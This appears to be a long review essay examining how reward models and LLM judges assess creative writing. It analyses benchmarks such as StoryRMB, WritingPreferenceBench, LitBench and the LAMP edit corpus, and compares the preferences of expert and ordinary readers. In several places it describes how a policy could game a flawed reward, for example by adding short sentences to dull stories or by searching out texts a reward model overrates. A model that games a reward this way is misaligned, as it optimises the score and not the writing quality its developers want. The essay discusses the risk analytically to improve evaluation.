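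Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward also kept a shortcut, treating varied sentence length, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality. The stories it selects score about 12% higher than the benchmark's correct answers on kurtosis, a measure of how much they mix very short and very long sentences. The gap is slightly larger when StoryReward picks the wrong story. A policy trained on such a reward could raise its score by adding short sentences throughout a dull story.

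### Whether human stories are the right answer

Several widely used reward models did worse than guessing on StoryRMB. One scored 14.9%, and a model trained on professional writers' edits scored 24.0%. Xia and colleagues explain that existing reward models favour machine-written stories, so they tend to pick the wrong story in sets where the correct choice is human-written.

That explanation depends on the human story being the best. The team assumed that it was the best of the four in each of 600 sets, and asked annotators to confirm this. The team then discarded the 91 sets where the annotators were unsure and kept the other 509, so annotators confirmed the assumption in 85% of the original sets.

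Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, got a very different result when readers did not know which stories were human. They collected ratings from 115 people for 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent language models. The human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The machine stories scored significantly higher on authenticity and on elaboration, meaning richness of detail. Readers with no preference would put the human story first in about a quarter of Xia's sets, rather than in 85% of them.

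The two experiments used different machine stories, and Xia's annotators were students of English, who may read more critically than Tutone's mixed group. But the tasks also differed, because one group was asked to confirm an answer and the other to find one. Some of the reward models' errors on StoryRMB may therefore be disagreements with the researchers' assumption.

Language models helped label the remaining 624 sets, which contain only machine-written stories. Four models ranked the stories, and the team compared their rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In 394 sets, tau averaged at least 0.6, which means that two models typically put about 80% or more of pairs in the same order. Annotators reviewed the models' combined ranking for these sets and kept it if they couldn't decide. They ranked the other 230 sets from scratch. When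 Xia and colleagues tried a common method of scoring stories with an LLM, it matched the benchmark on 94% of comparisons among machine stories but on only 54% of those involving a human story. The 94% is less impressive because language models had proposed most of the rankings for machine stories.

### Pairs matched for everything except taste

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove differences between paired texts that a judge could recognise without taste. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, including functional documents, advertising, fiction, poetry and scripts. Two writing instructors drafted the assignments, and 20 language models each wrote five answers to every assignment. An automated filter then removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure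 to follow the prompt.

Eleven trained evaluators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the surviving texts as 0 (unusable), 1 (formulaic), 2 (competent but predictable) or 3 (creative and publishable). The team kept a pair if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

Standard scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and LLM judges 53.9%, while generative reward models, which write out their reasoning, reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors and that judging taste requires explicit reasoning.

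The pairs were less closely matched than this conclusion requires. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, mostly because some of the preferred texts are very long. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, but a rule that always picked the longer text might still beat guessing. Flawed texts also passed the filter. Half or more of the rejected Chinese texts scored 1 or lower, and under the scoring guide a text can get a 1 for awkward word choice, a subheading on every paragraph, or even being in the wrong language. Some of the pairs therefore test whether a judge can spot bad writing, so scores near 50% are more surprising.

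### How many models stand behind each figure

The averages hide a small and uneven group of models. These are the seven reward models' overall accuracies.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
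| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 52.7% is the average of the eight scalar figures. One of the four scalar models, AceMath, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal place in seven of the eight genres. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match that closely, so the most likely explanation is a copying error, which would leave three distinct English results. Ying and colleagues describe the scalar models as statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but RM-Mistral's 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is more than eight standard errors above 50%.

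The 81.8% is one model's score in one language, not an average. When the three generative models are averaged in the same way as the scalar models, they score 64.6%, and their lead over the scalar models shrinks from 29 points to 12. Without the top model, the other two average 58.1%. In English, the best scalar model matches one of those two and outperforms the other.

The comparison within the generative group weakens the argument about reasoning even more. All three models belong to the RM-R1 series and write out their reasoning, yet two of the same size differ by 25 points in English. Something other than writing out reasoning, either in the top model or in how the team ran it, must account for much of its lead. Ying and colleagues also write in their discussion that the best bilingual reward model reaches only 62.5%, which is the 14B model's score and contradicts their own results for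 the top model. The 81.8% result needs to be replicated independently before anyone builds on it.

The average for LLM judges comes from 14 models, six of them from ByteDance, the company behind the study. Their scores varied widely. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above guessing, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Some LLM judges can therefore do this task to some extent, but none of the 14 came close to being reliable.

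### Which differences between genres are real

Ying and colleagues emphasise that a model's accuracy varies widely between genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. If the 1,200 English pairs were spread evenly over eight genres, each would have 150, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points. Two genres would then have to differ by around 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

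But the pairs are spread unevenly across genres. Fiction combines about 15 categories, while poetry, scripts and role-playing are one category each, with 20 to 40 pairs according to the paper. The percentages suggest that Chinese poetry has even fewer. Nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh, which would mean 11 pairs, with 18.2% being two right and 81.8% nine. The standard error with 11 pairs is 15 points. English scripts seem to have 23 pairs and English poetry 25, with standard errors of about 10 points. Most of the large swings involve these genres, and many could be luck.

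Some differences are too large or too regular for that. All 14 LLM judges did better on Chinese fiction than on Chinese promotional writing, by 17 to 38 points, and all 14 scored below 50% on the promotional texts. On those texts, the judges seem to share a preference that the human evaluators lacked. The same may be true of English scripts, where 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% and three got only four of the 23 pairs right. But all the judges saw the same 23 pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have lowered all their scores.

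### What disappears with the disagreements

The team kept a pair only if two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the gap between the texts was at least one point. If that gap is the average over three evaluators, a pair with one dissenter is kept only when the other two put the texts about two points apart, the distance between formulaic and publishable. These rules remove most close or evenly contested pairs, and with them much of the disagreement that a study of taste needs to examine.

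Before scoring, the evaluators also trained for eight hours, practising on 50 examples with agreed answers and discussing their disagreements. Such training makes labels more consistent and teaches people to apply a shared standard. The benchmark can therefore show whether a reward model identifies the texts this trained group considers clearly better, but it provides little evidence about readers who want different things.

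Removing hard pairs also raises the best accuracy a model could achieve, so a result of 53% is worse than it would be on an unfiltered sample. A high score would not carry over to pairs on which readers disagree. LitBench drops pairs with similar vote counts and StoryRMB drops sets where annotators were unsure, so all three benchmarks favour cases with a clear answer.

### Whether it helps a judge to write out its reasons

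Contrary to Ying and colleagues, Fein and colleagues found that reasoning made their A-or-B model less accurate. The original model scored 78% on LitBench, while a second version trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 72%.

This comparison is better controlled because the two versions used the same base models and the same story pairs. WritingPreferenceBench has no version of RM-R1 that skips the reasoning, so its generative models differ from the scalar ones in base model and training as well as in reasoning.

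LitBench tested only one kind of reasoning, however. The model learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with Reddit's votes 70% of the time when used as a judge. If the model also learned to weigh stories as GPT-4.1 does, its accuracy would end up near GPT-4.1's, and its 72% is close. Imitation could keep accuracy near that level even if reasoning that a model developed for the task would raise it. The version with explanations also improved as the base models grew, up to 74%, while the version without them hardly changed.

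An LLM's explanation may also have little to do with its verdict. Fein and colleagues found that most features of the explanations had almost no relation to whether the verdict was right. The main exception was plot, with accuracy 14.8 points higher when the explanation discussed it.

Results for general models don't show that reasoning helps either. Among Ying's 14 LLM judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. In the cleanest test, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B on part of WritingPreferenceBench with its reasoning mode on and off (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*). It scored 63.9% with reasoning and 61.6% without, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 3 points.

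These results give no good reason to think that writing out an assessment generally makes a model better at judging prose. Some ways of training a model to reason may still help, and the top RM-R1 model would be the first to re-examine.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues also provide a retest with newer judges. Their sample from WritingPreferenceBench appears to contain 263 pairs, each shown in both orders.

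| Judge | Accuracy | Chose the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

The newer models did no better than the best of Ying's judges, and an older open model scored highest. Giving the judges a rubric made almost no difference, except for GPT-5.2, whose score rose to 57.2%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures do not measure the best judges available now.

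Position bias explains some of the low scores but not others. A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once and wrong once, so it scores exactly 50% on that pair. The two columns together show how often each judge was right when it chose the same text in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on a minority of pairs and was right on 72% of them, so it predicts these evaluators' preferences reasonably well when order doesn't sway it. Kimi-K2.6 chose the same text on 89% of pairs but was right on only 57% of those, so its preferences are consistent but often differ from the evaluators'. The retest did not include the RM-R1 models, so the 81.8% has not been checked for position bias.

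### Ratings of surprise

To see which qualities an LLM judge recognises and which it misses, Tutone and his co-authors had Llama-3.3-70B rate their 200 stories on eleven qualities, with a fresh prompt for each. For the human-written stories, they calculated Kendall's tau between its ratings and the readers'. It was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the eleven, and 0.23 for overall creativity. For surprise it was 0.01, so the judge's ratings were essentially unrelated to how surprising readers found the stories.

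The judge gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, so no correlation could be calculated for those ratings. The judge's creativity ratings followed elaboration most closely and had no relation to surprise, while the readers' followed novelty, originality and surprise.

The study used only one judge, which was old by 2026. Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average, and 91% of the readers were native speakers of Italian, who could read the stories in machine translation. Noisy ratings pull every correlation towards zero, so they would explain why surprise did so much worse than elaboration only if readers also agree less about surprise. That is plausible, because a twist surprises only people who have not met it before. The judge also gave the human stories an average of 4.77 for surprise, which left little room to distinguish them.

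Even so, the result fits the Reddit votes. Twists were among the features Fein and colleagues noticed most in winning stories, and a judge that can't tell which stories surprised their readers will miss part of what those readers voted for. A reward model trained on the votes could learn to recognize that surprise, at least for the kinds of twists this forum's readers enjoy.

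## Professional writers' edits as training labels

An upvote applies to a whole story, so it does not show which sentences the reader liked. A writer who replaces a phrase shows where she saw a fault and what she would rather read. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) collected 8,035 such edits to machine-written paragraphs. They later used this material to train a reward model.

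### What the writers changed

GPT-4o turned published paragraphs, mostly from *New Yorker* fiction, into 1,057 writing instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B each answered about a third of them, with prompts to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers, all graduates or students of creative writing programmes, then edited the resulting paragraphs. They earned $100 for each batch of 25, which took about three hours.

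In a pilot, eight writers had used their own terms to name the faults they found. The team merged these 50 terms into seven categories, and the eighteen writers assigned one category to each edit.

| Fault | What it covers | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | Ill-fitting words, or "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences and missing transitions | 20% |
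| Needless exposition | Repeating a point or explaining what a reader can infer | 18% |
| Cliché | Phrases and images worn out by use | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that conveys little | Part of the remaining 17% |
| Lack of specificity | General statements where a scene needs detail | Part of the remaining 17% |
| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between past and present | Part of the remaining 17% |

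The proportions were similar for all three models, and the writers rated the three about equally without knowing which model had written what.

The writers agreed less about individual phrases. In one paragraph, some numbers were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back", another wrote a new image, and a third deleted it. Two labeled the phrase a cliché and one labeled it needless exposition. Across 50 paragraphs that all three edited, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match.

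### From an edited paragraph to a labelled pair

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) labels each edited paragraph as better than the original. The LAMP corpus had 1,282 such pairs by then, and the team used 1,000 for training. Each pair gave four training examples. Two showed both paragraphs, once in each order, with a label for the better one. The other two each showed one paragraph with the quality score, from 1 to 10, that the writer had given it before or after editing. One writer's median score for unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the team put all the writers' scores on a common scale.

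The two paragraphs in a pair share a subject and many sentences, so a reward model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn from than Branwen's, which compared unrelated tunes. But the label covers the whole paragraph, so if seven edits improve it and an eighth makes it worse, training treats all eight as improvements.

The label also relies on the editor's own judgment that her changes improved the paragraph. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the writers rank three versions of paragraphs they had not seen before, without knowing how the versions differed. The version edited by a writer had an average rank of 1.5, the one edited by a language model 1.99, and the unedited paragraph 2.51. The writer's version came first 65% of the time, so the labels are right more often than not, but some will be wrong.

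### What the 74% consists of

Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled the Writing Quality benchmark, a set of 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, to test their reward model. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the edit-trained model and for two of OpenAI's general models used as judges.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Source of the label | Comparisons | Edit-trained | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
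| Synthetic Mirror | Paragraphs by prize-winning authors and machine versions | Assumed: the author's is better | 1,120 | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and machine stories | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test | Unedited, machine-edited and writer-edited paragraphs | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Prize-winning authors and students imitating them | Assumed: the author's is better | 300 | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
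| LM Arena | Answers from two chatbots | Public votes | 1,959 | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 4,729 | 74.3% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

The 74.3% gives every dataset equal weight, however small. If every comparison counts equally, the figure is 70.0%.

The ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from two datasets, the LAMP test and Synthetic Mirror. On the other three, o3 did as well or better. The LAMP test uses the same kind of text as the training data, and in Synthetic Mirror the human paragraph is always the right answer. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror. It averaged 65.0% over the whole benchmark, more than any of the untrained language models, although its makers did not design it to judge quality. A reward model can therefore score fairly well on this benchmark by recognising human prose, and Xia's first reward model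 seems to have taken a similar approach. But Pangram scored only 56.5% on the LAMP test, so the edit-trained model must have learned more from the edits than how to recognise human prose.

The best version was also one of the smallest, built on ModernBERT-Large, a model that processes text but does not generate it. The best version of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B averaged 70.2% after training with explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each label. The same kind of model averaged 57.6% without the explanations and 67.3% when trained to generate them itself.

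The edit-trained model did no better than guessing on the LM Arena votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the votes may be noisy, but noise cannot be the whole explanation, because other models have since done better. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available reward models on this dataset and found accuracies from 52.8% to 59.2%. The paper's own generative reward model reached 65.2%.

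Their method learns from written comments instead of edits. A helper model learns from 12,000 comparisons in which people explained their verdicts to list the points that a sound assessment of two texts should cover. During training, the reward model receives a reward for picking the right text and an extra reward for covering those points correctly. Without the extra reward, its accuracy on the LM Arena votes was 62.1%. So the votes follow a pattern that a model can partly learn, but training on the edits of 18 writers did not produce that learning.

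### Machine prose against a Nobel laureate's

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, so it chose the machine's version over the prize-winning author's more than nine times in ten. Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate this preference with a passage by Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux about a dinner with her father at a smart restaurant in Tours, where the staff treated them with contempt. In the machine's version, the narrator announces "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". A language model chose this version and praised its emotional depth. The LAMP writers would probably have cut the line about social class as needless exposition.

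Bias toward a model's own output doesn't fully explain the preference for machine versions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote half of those in Synthetic Mirror. OpenAI's o3 instead chose the author's paragraph about two times in three, and five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 39.5%.

The LAMP test is more worrying for anyone who wants to use an LLM judge as a reward. Experts ranked its paragraphs, so the labels do not depend on an author's reputation. GPT-4o, o3 and two other reasoning models all scored between 37% and 42%. Scores this far below 50% mean the models tended to choose the version the experts liked less, so a policy trained on their choices would learn to write more of what the editors had cut.

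### One draft and twenty revisions

Chakrabarty and colleagues next used their reward model to choose between revisions. They used supervised fine-tuning on the recorded edits to train GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to list the faulty passages in a draft, rewrite each one and insert the rewrites. The fine-tuned model produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them. The team discarded any revision that scored below the draft and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n.

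In one draft, a 22-year-old narrator gives their first novel to their father, who predicts that the narrator will join the literary greats. After his death, the narrator finds his suitcase, "an ordinary object now imbued with significance", and his belief "remains a compass". The reward model scored this draft 3.30 out of 10. A revision picked at random from those that remained scored 4.43. Some of its sentences were simpler, but it kept the suitcase's significance and the compass metaphor. The best revision scored 6.84. It is about a third shorter, drops the compass metaphor, and ends "I swear I can still hear him now." Expert readers ranked the three versions in the same order.

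The best revision also introduces a fault. It mentions "how much death loomed over me" before the father has died, and nothing in the paragraph explains the threat.

For the blind test, the team prepared 100 sets like this one, covering fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Nine professional writers ranked them, three to each set. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Editing alone therefore helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from using the reward model to choose a revision.

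Overall, the writers preferred the version with the higher score 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed with the reward model 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than three points, but only 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less. GRPO can magnify these small differences, even though they predicted a writer's preference only slightly better than chance.

The 66% is higher than the 56.4% that Fein and colleagues found when readers compared the best and worst of 64 stories. But the readers behind the 66% came from the same kind of writing programme as the editors who supplied the labels, so both groups may have learned the same taste. Choosing from 20 revisions is also a mild test of the reward model, because a policy trained on the same scores could search much further for texts that the model overrates.

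### Phrases that are new and phrases that do not fit

For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 writers to look for faults like the death that looms over the narrator. Chakrabarty co-authored this study too. The writers read 50 passages from *New Yorker* fiction, 50 by two open models and a few by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. They gave 8,618 sets of ratings to highlighted expressions, judging whether each made sense alone, fitted its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

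The line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", from a human passage, passed the test of context. In a GPT-5 passage, somebody says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is unusual but failed the same test.

One easy way to reward originality would be to measure how rarely a phrase's word sequences occur in a huge collection of text. Rarer expressions were more likely to be rated creative, but raters called expressions in the rarest quarter creative only about 9% of the time. In the two open models' prose, rarer phrases were also less likely to fit their context, while human prose showed no such trend. Rewarding rarity would therefore risk producing more phrases that don't fit their context.

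Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the expressions that the writers had marked. They measured success with F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's selections that the writers had marked, with recall, the share of the writers' marked expressions that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the writers marked eight expressions as failing in context and a model selects ten, including four of those eight, its precision is 40%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 44 out of 100. Accuracy would be misleading because the writers marked only 8% of expressions. A model that selected nothing would be right 92% of the time, but its F1 would be zero.

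The leading models of 2025 scored above 40 at finding novel expressions and below 20 at finding those that failed in context. GPT-5, given a few examples, scored 41.3 on the first task and 13.5 on the second, compared with 9.6 and 2.3 for random selection.

When a judge supplies the reward, missing a bad phrase is more serious than missing a good one. If the judge overlooks a good phrase, the policy only misses some reward, but if it rewards a phrase for being new without noticing that it makes no sense in context, the policy learns to repeat the mistake. The policy can also produce strange phrases more easily than apt ones, so training would tend to exploit this weakness.

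Some of the difference between the two scores may come from the test's design. The study highlighted only about half of the expressions for rating. The writers could add creative expressions from the rest of the passage but not faulty ones, so a model would get no credit for finding a real fault outside the highlighted expressions. But even if this halved GPT-5's precision, correcting for it would still leave the F1 below 27, up from 13.5.

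A bigger doubt is whether the writers agreed on the faults. The study reports agreement of 0.72 on whether expressions fitted their context and 0.78 on whether they were novel, on a scale where coin tosses would give 0. These figures are high mainly because most expressions had no mark. Writers who marked 8% of expressions at random would reach about 0.71, and at the 7% rate for novelty they would reach 0.74. Another writer might therefore also have scored poorly at finding the marked faults. A reward cannot reliably penalize faults that models overlook or that writers disagree about.

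### Removing faults and writing well

One objection to training on edits is that they teach a model what to take out. Every category in the LAMP corpus is a fault, and only 8% of the edits were insertions of any length. A model could therefore learn to avoid all seven faults and still write dull paragraphs.

Models can learn more than deletion from edits, however. In one paragraph the model had written "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The writer replaced this with "time to think of what to say" and added that the character had not told the others her boyfriend was black. The edit removes a vague phrase and gives the scene a conflict. By the team's measure, about 30% of the edits other than deletions changed the meaning. Language models were worst at learning this kind of edit. Chakrabarty and colleagues found them good at simplifying purple prose but mostly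 poor at supplying specific detail.

Experts preferred the edited texts in both blind rankings, which is good evidence that removing these faults improves machine prose. Saakyan and colleagues also found that passages with higher scores from an edit-trained reward model contained more expressions that writers judged creative and more that fitted their context, so the reward has some connection with positive qualities. But both rankings compared edited paragraphs with their original drafts, and a reader can prefer the revised paragraph about the father every time without thinking it good. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their results are far below expert writing.

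The researchers ran into this limit when they wanted to score human work. They had trained the reward model only on machine paragraphs and their edited versions, and judged that it could not properly reward better human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five prize-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each with 7.5. After retraining, the reward model gave prize-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with medians between 4.8 and 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. The ranking is plausible, but the researchers had scored the added paragraphs by which group wrote them, not by judging each paragraph.

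## Expert readers and ordinary readers prefer different texts

The reward model trained on writers' edits matched public votes on chatbot answers only 51% of the time. The public may therefore want different things from a text than professional writers do, and a developer who collects preferences has to decide whose to use.

### Stories that readers called kitsch and enjoyed

Readers often rate machine writing above human writing in blind tests, yet many people find machine writing hollow. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that this is because language models produce kitsch, works that look like art but aim at mass appeal instead of an artistic purpose.

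They take their criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch relies on stock emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as nostalgia or love of family. Its form is competent and conventional, so the audience recognises the subject at once. It adds very little to what the audience already felt about the subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a holiday in Paris without changing how anyone sees the tower.

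Klinge and colleagues think training makes this outcome almost inevitable, because learning to predict the next word favours common phrases and preference training then favours whatever most judges like. They also argue that a model has no inner life and so no artistic intention, but that is a philosophical claim that a reading experiment can't test.

Their experiment used ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. GPT-4o summarised each story's premise in under 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In one of the human stories, Tom sips from a hidden bottle on a park bench and remembers being drunk in a playground, screaming for Bella. He still doesn't know where she is. In GPT-4o's version, Sam sits in an armchair with a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's toy lion, and the story ends with "a flicker of resolve" to honour her memory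 by changing.

In a pilot with 60 readers, 50.7% of votes named the machine's story as the kitschier of the two. The vote totals did not show that some readers used "kitsch" to mean sentimental and others used it to mean badly written. For the main study, 101 new readers each chose one of four definitions of kitsch and then compared five pairs of stories. For each pair, they said which story was kitschier and which they enjoyed more, without knowing where either came from.

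| Definition chosen | Readers | Found the machine's story kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more, having found it kitschier | Enjoyed the machine's story more, having found the human one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock emotions | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

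Readers judged the machine's story kitschier in 59.5% of votes and preferred reading it in 67%. The kitsch result depends heavily on which definition of kitsch readers chose. Those who chose the definitions in the top two rows, which correspond to academic accounts of kitsch, found the machine's story kitschier in about 80% of votes, compared with 38% for the other readers. But all four groups enjoyed the machine's stories more.

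Klinge and colleagues suggest that readers may like these stories because they are kitschy, and cite the 80% in the second row as the best illustration. That figure comes from 17 people with five votes each, and works out as 48 of 60 votes, against 13 of 25 when they found the human story kitschier. The definition this group had chosen also describes a kitschy story as "skillfully written and pleasant to read", so a reader who applied it had already partly answered the question about enjoyment. The definition of bad art likewise mentions stories that are not fun to read, which helps explain the 28.6%.

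The stock emotions group provides better evidence that judgements of kitsch and enjoyment are separate. Its members found the machine's story kitschier in 85% of votes but enjoyed it more in only 62%.

Klinge and colleagues warn against measuring artistic value by asking which text people like. They distinguish a work's aesthetic value, which is roughly how pleasing it is, from its artistic value, which depends on what it communicates and how originally and effectively it does so. Asking people what they like mainly measures aesthetic value, and a reward model trained on their answers would have the same limitation. A policy would get no extra reward for an ambiguity that made a story richer, and would lose reward if the ambiguity also made the story harder to enjoy.

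The experiment did not measure artistic value either, since nobody asked the readers which story was the better work of art. The conclusion that the machine's stories have little artistic value comes from the theory of kitsch. The experiment also used only ten pairs of stories, and a single model from 2024 wrote all the machine versions.

### Poems that were easier to understand

A 2024 study of poetry by Porter and Machery found a similar preference. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the style of canonical poets. Readers liked the imitations more than the poets' own work and were more likely to think a human had written the imitations. One imitation of Byron describes a woman "With eyes that shine like stars above" and a broken heart beneath her sweet smile. Klinge and colleagues summarise the results by saying that readers preferred the machine's poems because they were more straightforward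 and accessible.

Barbour, Gelder and Sumner (2025), in *Technologies of Literature*, object that the participants did not read much poetry, so the study showed only that such readers prefer formulaic verse to difficult verse. They quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who read the fifty machine poems and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase. Davis and the participants could both be right, since a banal poem can be easy to like. Researchers would have to show the same texts to experienced and inexperienced readers to find out whether experience changes the preference.

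### Two groups of readers, one set of imitations

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon studied this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), using imitations of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of these writers wrote passages of up to 450 words, based on 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

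The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The ordinary readers were 516 college-educated people in Britain and the United States. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine, without being told which was which. In some comparisons they chose the excerpt closer to the author's style, with an original passage for reference, and in others they chose the better-written one.

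The researchers then repeated the comparison with versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's excerpt.

| Readers | How the model worked | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | From a prompt | 29% | 27% |
| Ordinary | From a prompt | 51% | 57% |
| Expert | Fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% |
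| Ordinary | Fine-tuned on the author | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. They divide the odds that a reader chooses the machine's excerpt by the odds that the reader chooses the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to the machine, this gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) / ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

The 74% in the table corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16, although the machine won only about 2.9 times for every loss. The table's figures for prompted models come from applying the formula in reverse to odds ratios of 0.16, 0.13, 1.06 and 1.82. The researchers call the first two six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but experts chose the human excerpt between 2.5 and 2.8 times as often as the machine's.

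The two groups still differ widely. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the prompted excerpts score about 1 point below the human ones for writing quality when experts judge them, and 0.3 points above when ordinary readers do. Each pair had verdicts from three experts and 19 ordinary readers. If a developer pooled all 22, the prompted excerpts would win 53% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a slight preference for prose that experts rejected nearly three times in four.

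The ordinary readers, however, agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two ordinary readers chose the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes, but careless reading would have the same effect. The preference for machine prose appears only when many of these readers' votes are added together. The researchers also cite a blind quiz in the *New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's passages.

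The experts' verdicts may reflect more than quality, because the experts had also written the human excerpts. Pangram's detector identified 97% of the prompted machine prose, and the higher its score for an excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose that excerpt. The density of clichés accounted for 16% of this relationship, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25%. The rest could come from unmeasured faults, or from experts recognising machine prose and marking it down for that reason.

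### A style learned without a reward

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the authors' books as electronic files and split them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passage from the description and the author's name. They left out the passages the test was based on.

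The models learned by imitation through supervised fine-tuning, without a reward signal. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author.

The change reversed the experts' preference. They now chose the machine's excerpt 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. The quality figure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%, because it comes from 270 expert verdicts on 30 machine excerpts. Pangram's detector now flagged only 3% of the machine's excerpts.

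A model can therefore learn a distinct style without anyone turning that style into a reward. The authors' taste already showed in their words and sentences, and the researchers selected it by choosing whose books to use. The amount of text they had for an author made no clear difference to how often readers preferred the result.

The experts disliked the usual prose of GPT-4o, which had already been through preference training. The experiment included no version of the model from before that training, so it can't show that preference training caused the faults and imitation removed them. It does show that the faults were not a fixed limit on what the model could write.

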